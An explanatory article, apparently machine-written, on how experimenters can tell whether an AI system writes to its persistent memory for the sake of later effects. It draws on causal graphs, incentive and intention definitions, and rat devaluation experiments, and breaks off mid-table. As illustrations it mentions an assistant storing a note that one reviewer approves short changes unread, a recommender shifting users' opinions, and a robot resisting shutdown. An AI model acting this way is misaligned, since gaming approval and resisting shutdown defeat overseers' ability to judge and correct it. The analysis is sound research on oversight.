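# Testing whether an AI system writes to its memory for the sake of later effects

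## Memory writes, side effects and aims

A large language model, a program that produces text and code in response to text, can take into account only a limited stretch of text at one time, called its context window. Each new session, meaning one bounded run of an AI system, starts with a fresh window. Developers therefore give many systems a persistent memory, usually a set of files or database entries, which is all that carries over between sessions. A memory write is text or data that the system stores in one session and that a later session can load. The system that stores it is the writer. Whoever or whatever loads it later is the reader, which may be the same model, another model or a person.

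A memory write usually influences what happens next if it is read, but the system may not have written it for the sake of that influence. A coding assistant may record that the tests need a local database because it summarises every step it takes, because it will need the reminder in an hour, because the user told it to, or because the note will help the next session go better. The note could be identical in each case. The reason matters when deciding how far to trust a system that has a memory, because a system that shapes its notes to bring about a later result may keep doing so in situations its developers did not foresee, and they may not want that result. Experimenters can try to tell the cases apart by changing whether anyone will read the memory, who will read it and what will happen as a result, and checking whether the writing changes.

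### The write-and-read loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reduces such a system to two equations. In slightly simplified form they are

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the system receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message or the output of a program. The function $R$ retrieves whatever in the memory $M_t$ seems relevant to that input, and $\pi$ turns the input and the retrieved memory into an action $a_t$. The environment returns feedback $o_t$. The update function $U$ produces the new memory from the old memory, the input, the action and the feedback. (Du's full version also includes the system's current goals in the first equation and a reward-like signal in the second.) Because the new memory affects the next action, which in turn affects later memory, one bad write can do damage for many steps.

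Most of these steps fall inside a single session. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates memory that a system uses within a task from memory that it uses across tasks. We are concerned here with what carries over between sessions. Each session begins with the memory store as the previous session left it.

Systems differ in who or what controls $U$. In the *Rosetta Memory* (2026) design, the system appends a summary of its observation and action after every step without deciding whether to write, although the wording may still vary if a model composes the summary. Other systems give the model storage commands and let it choose when to use them. *AtomMem* (2026) goes further and treats each action as a pair, with one part for the task and one for the memory, which lets developers train the memory part by reinforcement learning (adjusting a system so that it does more of what earns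 reward). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that such training is increasingly replacing hand-written rules.

The notation in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a memory update into a rule that chooses an action, such as storing, summarising or deleting, and a function that carries it out. The rule may be hand-written, model-driven or learned. Any question about why a system wrote a note is a question about this rule. The rule is part of the system's policy, which determines what the system does, including what it writes, given what it observes.

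An AI system that writes a note often cannot be sure that the note will ever be read, though the equations may suggest more certainty. Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, keeps an index of its own notes and loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of it at the start of a conversation, whichever limit comes first. It keeps more detailed notes in separate files and opens them if it needs them. Copilot, the coding assistant of the code-hosting company GitHub, deletes memories after 28 days, and the owner of a code repository can delete them sooner, according to a product announcement from GitHub (2026).

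### Four explanations of a note

A note may be a by-product of how the system runs. If the software appends a summary after every step, the summary exists because the step happened. Training can produce a similar habit without a hand-written rule. Du describes a system that learned, through reinforcement learning, to summarise its intermediate results before its context window filled up. A system trained this way might keep summarising at the same point in every task, even when the summary served no purpose. The reward would explain how the habit arose, but not what the trained system now responds to.

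A system may also use a note as scratch paper. Long tasks overflow the context window, and a system that has written down its progress can continue after the window is cleared. The benefit falls entirely within the current session, so the explanation for the note doesn't depend on the file lasting beyond that session or on a later session opening it.

A system may also write to its memory because someone told it what to record. When a user asks Claude Code to remember that a project uses one package manager rather than another, it saves the request to its notes. Developers also give standing instructions to store memories. GitHub (2026), in an engineering post on Copilot's memory, describes prompting its agents to check a stored memory against the code before using it and, if the code supports it and it seems useful, to store it again to refresh its date. An agent that does this may only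 be following the prompt.

The remaining explanation is that the system writes an entry because of the effect it will have on later sessions that load it. GitHub designed its storage tool for this purpose, and agents are meant to call it when they discover something "likely to have actionable implications for future tasks". Anthropic says Claude Code decides what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation. Both statements describe a design, and a design can succeed even if the model doesn't consider later effects when it writes.

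Several of these explanations can apply to the same note. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models a directory of files to write to. According to its documentation, the software automatically adds an instruction telling the model to record its progress and to assume that its context may be reset at any moment. A progress note written under that instruction both follows it and helps the model with its current task. The note may also help a later session, since Anthropic recommends ending each session of a long software project by updating a progress log for the next one. There may be no single reason for such a note, but one can still ask whether it would have been different if one of the reasons had been absent.

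### Wanted and unwanted later effects

Memory is meant to be useful later, so writing for a later effect is often what the developer wants. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change finds that three files must all carry the same version number. It stores that fact with the files' locations, and the next agent to edit one of them can then update the others. A developer would not want to train this kind of influence away. In GitHub's randomised comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. The gain for its code reviewer was smaller, with 77% positive feedback on comments with memories and 75% without.

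The practical question is which later effect the system is writing for. Suppose a company judges its coding assistant by how often reviewers approve its changes. The assistant might store one note that reviewers on this project expect a test with every change, and another that one reviewer approves any short change without reading it. Both notes raise later approval rates, but only the first improves the code. The assistant has a reason to store both if it writes for the sake of approval, and a reason to leave out the second if it writes for the sake of the code.

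*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws the distinction needed here, between a decision's incidental influence on a variable and influence directed at that variable. Its example of incidental influence is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any valve could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

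A memory write has incidental influence when one of its later effects played no part in why the system wrote what it did. It has incentive-driven influence when a later effect helps explain the write, because the write would have been different without that effect. One note can have both. The note about version numbers may help the next agent avoid a bug, and it also takes up a little of that agent's context window. The second effect is presumably incidental, because the writer would probably have stored the note even if it took up no space.

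### Causal graphs and a running example

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second when the other variables are held fixed. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, give an example in which an arrow runs from a sprinkler to the grass. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance of doing so if it is off.

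An intervention changes how a variable gets its value, for instance by forcing the sprinkler on regardless of what would otherwise have determined its state. This differs from observing a value. With the numbers above, seeing green grass should raise the probability someone assigns to the sprinkler having been on from 30% to about 59%, but painting the grass green should leave it at 30%, because no arrow leads from the grass to the sprinkler.

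The graph includes a policy when somebody chooses the value of a variable. If Mr Jones runs the sprinkler, his policy might be to turn it on whenever it is not raining. He may change that policy if he learns that the lawn now responds differently to water, but he cannot do so if nobody tells him before he decides.

The same tools apply to a small example that will recur. A coding assistant is finishing a task and may add a recommendation to its notes. Writing it takes effort away from the task, which lowers the probability of success in the present session by 0.1. If the assistant writes the recommendation, a later session loads it with probability $r$. The later session succeeds with probability 0.8 if it loads the recommendation and 0.3 otherwise. In the graph, arrows run from the write to success in the present session, from the write to the loading of the note, and from the loading to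 success in the later session. The note affects the later session only through the loading.

Loading the note is worth $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, so writing it has an expected later benefit of $0.5r$. If success counts equally in both sessions, writing pays only when

$$0.5r > 0.1, \quad \text{that is, when } r > 0.2.$$

| Probability of loading, $r$ | Later success if the assistant writes | Net gain from writing |
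|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.40 |

These numbers are invented, and the jump from 0.3 to 0.8 is far larger than the seven percentage points that GitHub measured for its coding agent's whole memory. The equal weighting of present and later success is also an assumption. An assistant that gave later success half the weight of present success would need $r$ above 0.4, and one that gave later success no weight would never give up any present success for the later session's sake.

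### Why logs are not enough

A developer will normally have logs of what the assistant saw, what it wrote, whether a later session loaded the note, and how that session went. Even a large number of these logs may not be enough to determine why the assistant writes to its memory.

Even whether the notes help is hard to establish from observational records. An assistant may write more notes in tidy, well-documented projects, where later sessions would have succeeded anyway. Hammond and colleagues point out that the joint probabilities of the sprinkler being on and the grass being wet do not determine what an intervention would do without a causal graph, since the same probabilities fit an arrow in either direction. *3 layer causal hierarchy* states the general point that interventional questions "cannot be answered from purely observational information". GitHub avoided this problem by running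 an experiment that compared merge rates with and without memory, and the result is good evidence that memory helps. But the experiment measured the effects of notes once they existed, so it does not show why the agents wrote them.

If $r$ is 0.6 in every logged session of the running example, four different assistants would all write the note. The first has a habit of recording recommendations, the second is instructed to record them, and the third uses the note as scratch paper, with a benefit that covers the cost before the session ends. The fourth writes for the sake of the later session, because the expected benefit of 0.3 exceeds the cost of 0.1. Their logs are identical, and more sessions at the same value of $r$ would not distinguish them. If $r$ fell to 0.1 and the assistants knew it, the expected benefit would be 0.05, which is below the cost, and only the fourth assistant would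 lose its reason to write.

Real logs contain some variation in $r$ because memories expire, owners delete them, and some indexes grow past their loading limit. But an index past its limit probably belongs to a large, old project, which differs from a new one in many other ways that could affect what an assistant writes. An analyst can adjust for the differences that the logs record, but has to assume that the rest do not affect the writes.

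A reason stated in a note also doesn't establish why the system wrote it. Copilot's memories have a "reason" field, and in GitHub's example the agent fills it with a remark about keeping the locations synchronised in future updates. That sounds like writing for a later effect, but a model that wrote the note out of habit or on instruction would also fill the field because the format includes it. The stated reason is itself an output of the policy being tested. Du lists explaining why a system chose a particular memory action among the open problems of learned memory control.

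## What makes a later effect the reason for a write

An experimenter who changes whether anyone will load a note has to decide beforehand which result would count as writing for a later effect. Researchers have proposed three definitions that can be used to decide this. The first is based on what the system stands to gain through the effect, the second on what it would do if the effect were going to happen anyway, and the third on whether its policy changes when the consequences of its actions change. The definitions give the same answer for most notes, but when their answers differ, the same experiment can support opposite conclusions depending on which one the experimenter uses.

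### Instrumental control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal graphs that mark some variables as decisions, whose values the system chooses, and others as utilities, which add up to its objective. In the running example, the write is the decision, and the two successes are the utilities if the objective counts them equally.

An instrumental control incentive exists on a variable $X$ if the system's choice matters to its objective by way of $X$. To check this, one compares the total utility $U$ under an optimal policy with $U_{X_d}$, the total utility if $X$ behaved as it would have under some other decision $d$ while the actual decision kept all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

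$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where both averages take account of what the system has already observed.

Let $p$ be the chance of success in the present session if the assistant does not write. At $r = 0.6$ the optimal policy is to write, which gives a total of $(p - 0.1) + 0.6 = p + 0.5$. If the assistant wrote but the loading went as though it had written nothing, the total would be $(p - 0.1) + 0.3 = p + 0.2$. The totals differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the loading.

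At $r = 0.1$ the optimal policy is to write nothing, but the incentive still exists. Not writing gives $p + 0.3$, and the total would rise to $p + 0.35$ if the loading behaved as though the assistant had written. This gain of $0.05$ is smaller than what the assistant would lose by writing the note. So an incentive of this kind can exist on an effect that even a perfectly rational assistant does not pursue.

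The concept of an instrumental control incentive is useful mainly because one can check for the incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. In the running example, the path runs from the write through the loading to later success. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, so the incentive is impossible whatever the numbers are.

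The presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because "admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), accordingly presents such criteria as a way to detect possible incentives. The running example has the same graph at $r = 0$, where the write does not benefit the later session. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is or how well the system pursues its objective. An assistant that records recommendations out of habit fits the same graph as one that weighs the later benefit.

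The criterion is more useful for designing a system than for diagnosing one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that earns reward for clicks and can therefore gain by changing its users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users' preferences, so that no path leads from the users' changed opinions to the reward. Similarly, a developer could reward a coding assistant only for the present session. But the conclusion holds only if the graph is accurate. If the developer actually scores each session a week later, after other sessions have built on its work, there is again a path to the reward through the loading. Training may also leave the system with a different objective from the one in the graph.

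### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this for AI systems. Leaving out some detail about random circumstances, a system that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

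$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set than $Y$ would do. The left side is the expected utility of what the system does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative, except that the variables in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$. If the alternative is now at least as good, the system had no further reason to prefer $\pi$.

At $r = 0.6$ the left side for the assistant that writes is $p + 0.5$. Suppose it doesn't write, but the later session still succeeds exactly when it would have after the write. The total is then $p + 0.6$, so the assistant intends the later success. Holding the loading as it would have been after the write, instead of the success, gives the same total, so the assistant also intends the loading as a means to that success. Ward and colleagues want means to count as intended. In their example, a robot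 that sets out to fetch coffee also intends to acquire the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first.

Their full definition also picks out the occasions on which the system intends an outcome. They describe a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The recommender does not intend the watching on those occasions, because it would have happened whatever the recommender showed. After a write at $r = 0.6$, 60 later sessions in every 100 succeed on average, but 30 of these would have succeeded anyway, assuming that loading the recommendation never turns a success into a failure. The assistant intentionally brings about only the other 30.

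Intention depends on what the system believes. Philosophers have long discussed the case of a man who, while driving to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend that death, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is. Likewise, an assistant that believes $r$ is 0.6 may write for the sake of a later session even if the developer has turned loading off without telling it. An assistant that believes its notes will be deleted before anyone reads them cannot be writing for later readers. The assistant's reasons depend on the value of $r$ it assumes, so an experiment that changes the true value without its knowledge does not change them.

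Whether a later effect is the reason for a write also depends on what the system could have done instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative was no job, but only to impress her if it was another job at the same pay. The same applies to the assistant that notes which reviewer approves short changes without reading them. If the alternative was to leave the file empty, it may be writing to get later work approved. If the alternative was the note that reviewers expect tests, and that note takes no more effort to write, only the extra approval is left to explain its choice. An experimenter interested in that choice should offer the assistant both notes.

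### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Because nobody can look up an AI system's beliefs directly, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the experimenter fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that chooses the best policy under every possible change and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, if at all.

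They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. One system had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another system, trained with coins in many positions, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it. A graph with the coin as the utility would have been the same for both systems.

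The same paper describes tests on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The researchers gave it the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that this was a good choice and gave no hint. When the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. The apple condition is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 did not drop the goal just because the user had named a fruit. However, the paper presents only one exchange for each condition, and the researchers judged for themselves whether the meaning of a reply had changed. I would treat these exchanges as demonstrations of a method and as weak evidence of how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

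One test by Ward and colleagues gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless. If so, the refusal doesn't show that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, though a naive reading of the test would imply it. An experimenter who tells an assistant that nobody will read its notes runs the same risk, because the assistant may take the message as a hint that the developer does not want notes, and stop writing for that reason.

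### Adaptation to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, without referring to beliefs or utilities, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock in the pipe doesn't meet this definition. Neither does software that appends a summary after every step, because it would do so even if the summaries were useless.

This definition allows a wider range of experiments than fixing an outcome does. The experimenter can raise or lower $r$, or reverse the effect of the note. Suppose the project changes so that the note's recommendation is wrong, and a later session that loads the note succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8. At $r = 0.6$, writing the note would then reduce later success from 0.3 to 0.18. An assistant that writes for the later session's sake should stop writing the note, while one that writes out of a fixed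 habit should continue. However, an assistant instructed to record only correct recommendations would also stop, so this change distinguishes the explanations less cleanly than changing $r$ does.

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for using such changes to work out both whether a policy adapts and what it is for. As with Mr Jones and his sprinkler, the system can adapt only if it learns of the change before it settles on a policy.

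### Cases where the definitions disagree

Ward and colleagues describe a man, Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He foresees the loss of the car but doesn't intend it, since he would still want to light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. If Bob doesn't care about the car, no arrow leads from it to his utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. But if he would slightly prefer the car to survive, a path runs from the fire through the car to his utility. There is then an instrumental control incentive on the car, even though its destruction is only a reason not to light the fire.

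Notes have side effects like this. Suppose that the recommendation takes up space in the later session's context window, and that this lowers the probability of success from 0.82 to 0.80 in a session that loads it. There is an instrumental control incentive on the space, because the total would change if the note took up none. The assistant does not intend to use up the space, because losing the space whether or not it wrote the note would give it no reason to stop writing. A test of adaptation is harder to interpret. The assistant would stop if the drawback grew from 0.02 to more than about 0.35, so its policy responds to the size of a drawback that it merely tolerates. To find out whether the assistant writes *for* an effect, the experimenter should remove the effect and see whether the writing stops.

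Even that can fail when a write has two later effects and either would be reason enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill two people and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If he knew that one of them would die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. If we checked one death at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. Their definition, like that of Ward and colleagues, therefore uses the smallest *set* of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

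Suppose two later sessions might each load the assistant's recommendation, with $r = 0.6$ for both. The expected benefit is 0.3 from each session, and writing carries a penalty of 0.1. If the experimenter switches off loading for only one session, writing still has a net benefit of 0.2, so the assistant still writes. Two experiments that each switch off a different session would therefore find no effect, although the assistant writes entirely for the sake of these sessions and would stop if neither could load the note. All three definitions can in principle identify both effects, but a test of intention or adaptation has to vary them together.

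Ward and colleagues concede that testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten possible later effects have 1,023 combinations. A plan that needs fewer tests is to switch off all the effects, check that the writing stops, and then restore them one at a time. An effect that brings the writing back by itself is a sufficient reason. This plan misses reasons that only work together. Another example from Ward and colleagues is a woman who donates to charity to help people, look good to her friends and save tax, but who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits.

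The choice of variables can also change which effects count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a student who values both good grades and the job they bring. Fixing the grades also fixes the job, so the smallest set contains only the grades, and by their definition she does not intend to get the job. They solve this by adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment at the grades. The same problem would arise if a developer rewarded an assistant both for later success and for how often sessions loaded its notes. Guaranteeing the loading would secure both rewards, so the definition would wrongly leave out later success. Recording the reward for loading as a separate variable would help.

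The definitions differ most on a system that does the right thing and never adapts. An assistant might have learned to write recommendations in training, when $r$ was 0.6, and now have a completely fixed policy, so that it writes them whatever it learns about $r$. There is an incentive on the loading as long as $r$ stays above zero, because the incentive is a fact about the assistant's situation. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the assistant alone is not an agent. They say the same of a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By this definition, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, and so is the assistant together with its training. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, the assistant alone also has no intention. Under their belief-based definition,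 it could have one if it represented the later session and its benefit, but its writing would not reveal this.

The relevant verdict depends on what a developer is deciding. A developer predicting what this assistant will do after $r$ falls needs to know that it will keep writing, while one planning to retrain it needs to know that training may well produce different notes. A language model with fixed parameters doesn't necessarily belong in this category, since GPT-4 changed its replies when the prompt changed, without retraining.

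### How psychologists test a rat's reasons

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so for the sake of the food, or out of a habit that no longer depends on what the lever delivers. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour through two experimental procedures. Contingency degradation breaks the link between the action and the outcome, and outcome devaluation makes the outcome less attractive. In the causal graph, the first procedure cuts the path from the decision to the outcome, and the second cuts the path from the outcome to the utility.

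Adams and Dickinson reported the classic devaluation experiment in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later, they let some of the rats eat the pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes illness. Comparison rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. The rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness ate fewer of them and also pressed the lever less in a later test. The lever delivered no pellets during that test, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that the pellets had become unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

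Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but makes it available without the action. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. For each second of a session, he set one probability of water if the rat pressed and another if it did not, which let him control the difference between the two however fast the rat pressed. If the probabilities are equal, pressing gains the rat nothing. According to the review, animals typically press less after free rewards have made reward depend less on pressing. In a more recent mouse experiment, *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, the degraded group received pellets regardless of what the mice did, but at the same average interval as the other group. This guards against animals responding less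 simply because they are getting more food.

The closest match in the memory case is to give the later session the recommendation whether or not the assistant writes it. Let $s$ be the probability that the later session receives the recommendation from the developer if the assistant writes nothing. The expected benefit of writing then falls from $0.5r$ to $0.5(r - s)$, and at $r = 0.6$ writing has a net benefit only if $s$ is below 0.4. The match for devaluation is to make later success worthless to the assistant, for instance by telling it that the developer has cancelled the later task. If later success counts for a fraction $w$ of present success, writing at $r = 0.6$ has a net benefit only if $w$ is above one third.

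| Change, starting from $r = 0.6$ | Later success if the assistant writes | Later success if it does not | Net gain from writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| No session loads the note | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| The developer supplies the recommendation if the assistant does not ($s = 0.6$) | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Later success no longer counts | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Turning off the loading also breaks the link between writing and later success, but this is more like stopping a lever from delivering food. Later success falls to 0.30, and an assistant that learns of the failures might respond to them, perhaps by writing more. Supplying the recommendation independently avoids this problem by keeping later success at 0.60.

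A devaluation test needs a check that the outcome has lost its value. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had learned to avoid their food ate less of it even inside the test chamber, yet pressed the lever as much as before. Breaking the link between pressing and food had not reduced their pressing either. Without the eating test, one could suppose that the rats still wanted the food. With an assistant, the experimenter could check that it treats the later task as cancelled, for example by seeing whether it still sets aside time or files for it. If it has clearly abandoned the task in every other way but keeps writing recommendations for it, later success on that task is probably not why it writes them.

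Many rat experiments use two levers that deliver different foods, and devalue only one of the foods. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats pressed the lever for the devalued food less than the other lever, whether or not they had received cocaine. A general loss of appetite or energy would have reduced pressing on both. An assistant that keeps notes for two projects allows the same comparison. If the developer cancels one project and the assistant stops writing notes for that project only, it has not just become less inclined to write in general.

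## Inferring the writer's goals from a mechanised causal graph

The rat experiments test one link at a time, either between the lever and the food or between the food and its value. A note usually leads to later success through a longer chain of effects, and a system could be writing for the sake of any of them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding out which. The experimenter first draws a causal graph that includes the system's policy and everything the policy responds to, then applies a simple rule to label some variables as decisions and others as the goals of those decisions.

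### Mechanism variables

The causal graphs so far contain ordinary variables, such as whether the assistant writes a note in a particular session. Kenton and colleagues pair each one with a mechanism variable, which represents how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For example, the probability $r$ that a later session loads a stored note is a mechanism variable. A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable and marks the mechanisms with a tilde, so if $N$ is the note, $\tilde N$ is the writer's policy for producing it.

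The paper's first example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism that determines the cheese's location to the mouse's policy.

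This arrow seems to run backwards in time, because the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain it by imagining that the mouse repeats the task many times. Outcomes in early rounds shape the mouse's policy in later ones, and the graph compresses all the rounds into one. Likewise, later success can affect how an assistant writes a note only if earlier sessions shaped the assistant or it has information about what will happen.

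The repeated task also separates two kinds of intervention. A mechanism intervention changes how the world responds in every round, so the system can adapt its policy. An example is running an assistant in an environment that always empties its memory file, and letting it find this out. An object-level intervention changes one variable in one round, after the policy has settled, such as emptying the file once after the assistant has finished.

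### Drawing the arrows

The method for finding arrows is leave-one-out causal discovery. To test for an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, the experimenter fixes every other variable in the graph, written together as $Z$, and then changes $X$. There is an arrow if, for at least one setting $z$ and one pair of values $x$ and $x'$,

$$\Pr(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x, Z = z)) \neq \Pr(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x', Z = z))$$

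where $\mathrm{do}$ marks the values that the experimenter sets. Since nothing else can move, any change in $Y$ must come directly from $X$.

The method works even if the arrows between mechanisms form a loop. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that agents choose their policies based on both how the environment works and the other agents' policies. If a writer adapts its notes to how a reader uses them, and the reader adapts to how the writer chooses notes, there are arrows in both directions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which develops this kind of graph, represents each agent's choice by a rationality relation. This relation specifies which policies the agent might adopt for each setting of the mechanisms that matter to it.

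An arrow into a policy shows that the system adapts, but not what it adapts for. The mouse's policy also depends on the ice, because a mouse that usually slid the wrong way should choose the opposite side. Yet it presumably cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. To separate means from ends, Kenton and colleagues use a *structural mechanism intervention*, which makes a variable $V$ independent of its ordinary causes $\mathrm{Pa}_V$:

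$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}_V, \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v))$$

For example, the experimenter could make the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stands. The ice would then no longer matter to a mouse that wanted cheese and knew about the change.

An arrow from a mechanism $\tilde X$ to a policy $\tilde D$ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

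- The policy still responds to $\tilde X$ after the experimenter has cut $X$ off from everything it directly affects.
- The policy stops responding to $\tilde X$ after the experimenter has cut the decision $D$ off from everything it directly affects.

The condition on $X$ picks out variables that matter to the system in themselves, and the condition on $D$ rules out responses that have nothing to do with the decision's consequences. The condition on $X$ is met if the response survives in at least one setting where $X$ is cut off, but the condition on $D$ is met only if the response disappears in every setting where $D$ is cut off.

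The final step classifies the variables by fixed rules. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility (something a decision is for) if one runs out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. In the mouse example, the choice is a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable.

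### Three kinds of writer

The following application to memory is an illustration and does not come from Kenton and colleagues. It extends the running example to five variables: the note $N$, the text $L$ that a later session loads, the later action $A$, later success $S$ and the present payoff $P$. The arrows form two paths, $N \to P$ and $N \to L \to A \to S$.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that can take their values independently of one another, so the graph has "loaded text" where the earlier one had "loading". A later session cannot load a note that nobody wrote, but the experimenter can give it the text of a recommendation that the assistant never wrote.

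Four numbers describe the mechanisms other than the writer's policy:

- $k$ is the change in present success from writing.
- $r$ is the probability that a later session loads the recommendation if the assistant wrote it.
- $c$ is how much loading the recommendation raises the probability that the reader follows it.
- $g$ is how much following it raises the probability of later success.

If present and later success count equally, the net gain from writing is

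$$k + r\,c\,g$$

The earlier numbers were $k = -0.1$, $c = 1$ and $g = 0.5$. With $r = 0.6$ the net gain is again 0.2.

Three assistants differ in when they write the recommendation. The habitual writer always writes it. The present-focused writer writes it only if doing so helps the current session, which means $k$ is above zero. The forward-looking writer counts both sessions equally and writes it only if $k + rcg$ is above zero.

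| Present effect, $k$ | Later conditions | Habitual | Present-focused | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | $r = 0.6$ | writes | writes | writes |
| +0.1 | $r = 0$ | writes | writes | writes |
| −0.1 | $r = 0.6$ | writes | does not | writes |
| −0.1 | $r = 0.1$ | writes | does not | does not |
| −0.1 | $r = 0.6$, reader ignores the text ($c = 0$) | writes | does not | does not |
| −0.1 | $r = 0.6$, action has no effect on success ($g = 0$) | writes | does not | does not |

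When the note helps the present session, all three assistants write it even if no later session will load anything. An experimenter who varied $r$ only under these conditions would wrongly conclude that none of them cared about later sessions. Leave-one-out discovery therefore checks every setting of the other variables, and an experiment on memory should include settings in which the note does not help the present session. A manageable design sets $r$, $c$ and $g$ each to its normal value or to zero, and $k$ to +0.1, 0 or −0.1. These 24 combinations are enough to find every arrow into these assistants' policies and to test whether the arrow from later success is terminal.

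No arrows run into the habitual writer's policy, since none of the changes affects it. The note is therefore a chance variable, and the graph contains no agent. The present-focused writer's policy has one incoming arrow, from the mechanism of the present payoff. This arrow is a terminal edge, so the note is a decision and the present payoff is its utility.

The forward-looking writer's policy responds to all four mechanisms, but two of the arrows are not terminal. If the reader ignores whatever it loads, the net gain is $k$ for every value of $r$, so the writer stops responding to the loading probability. If the later action has no effect on success, the net gain is again $k$, and the writer stops responding to how the reader uses the text. The arrow from later success is terminal because later success has no effects in the graph to cut. The arrow from the present payoff is terminal for the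 same reason. The response to $g$ does still disappear when the note affects neither the present payoff nor the loaded text.

| Writer | Mechanisms that its policy responds to | Sources of terminal edges | Status of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | none | none | chance variable |
| Present-focused | present payoff | present payoff | decision |
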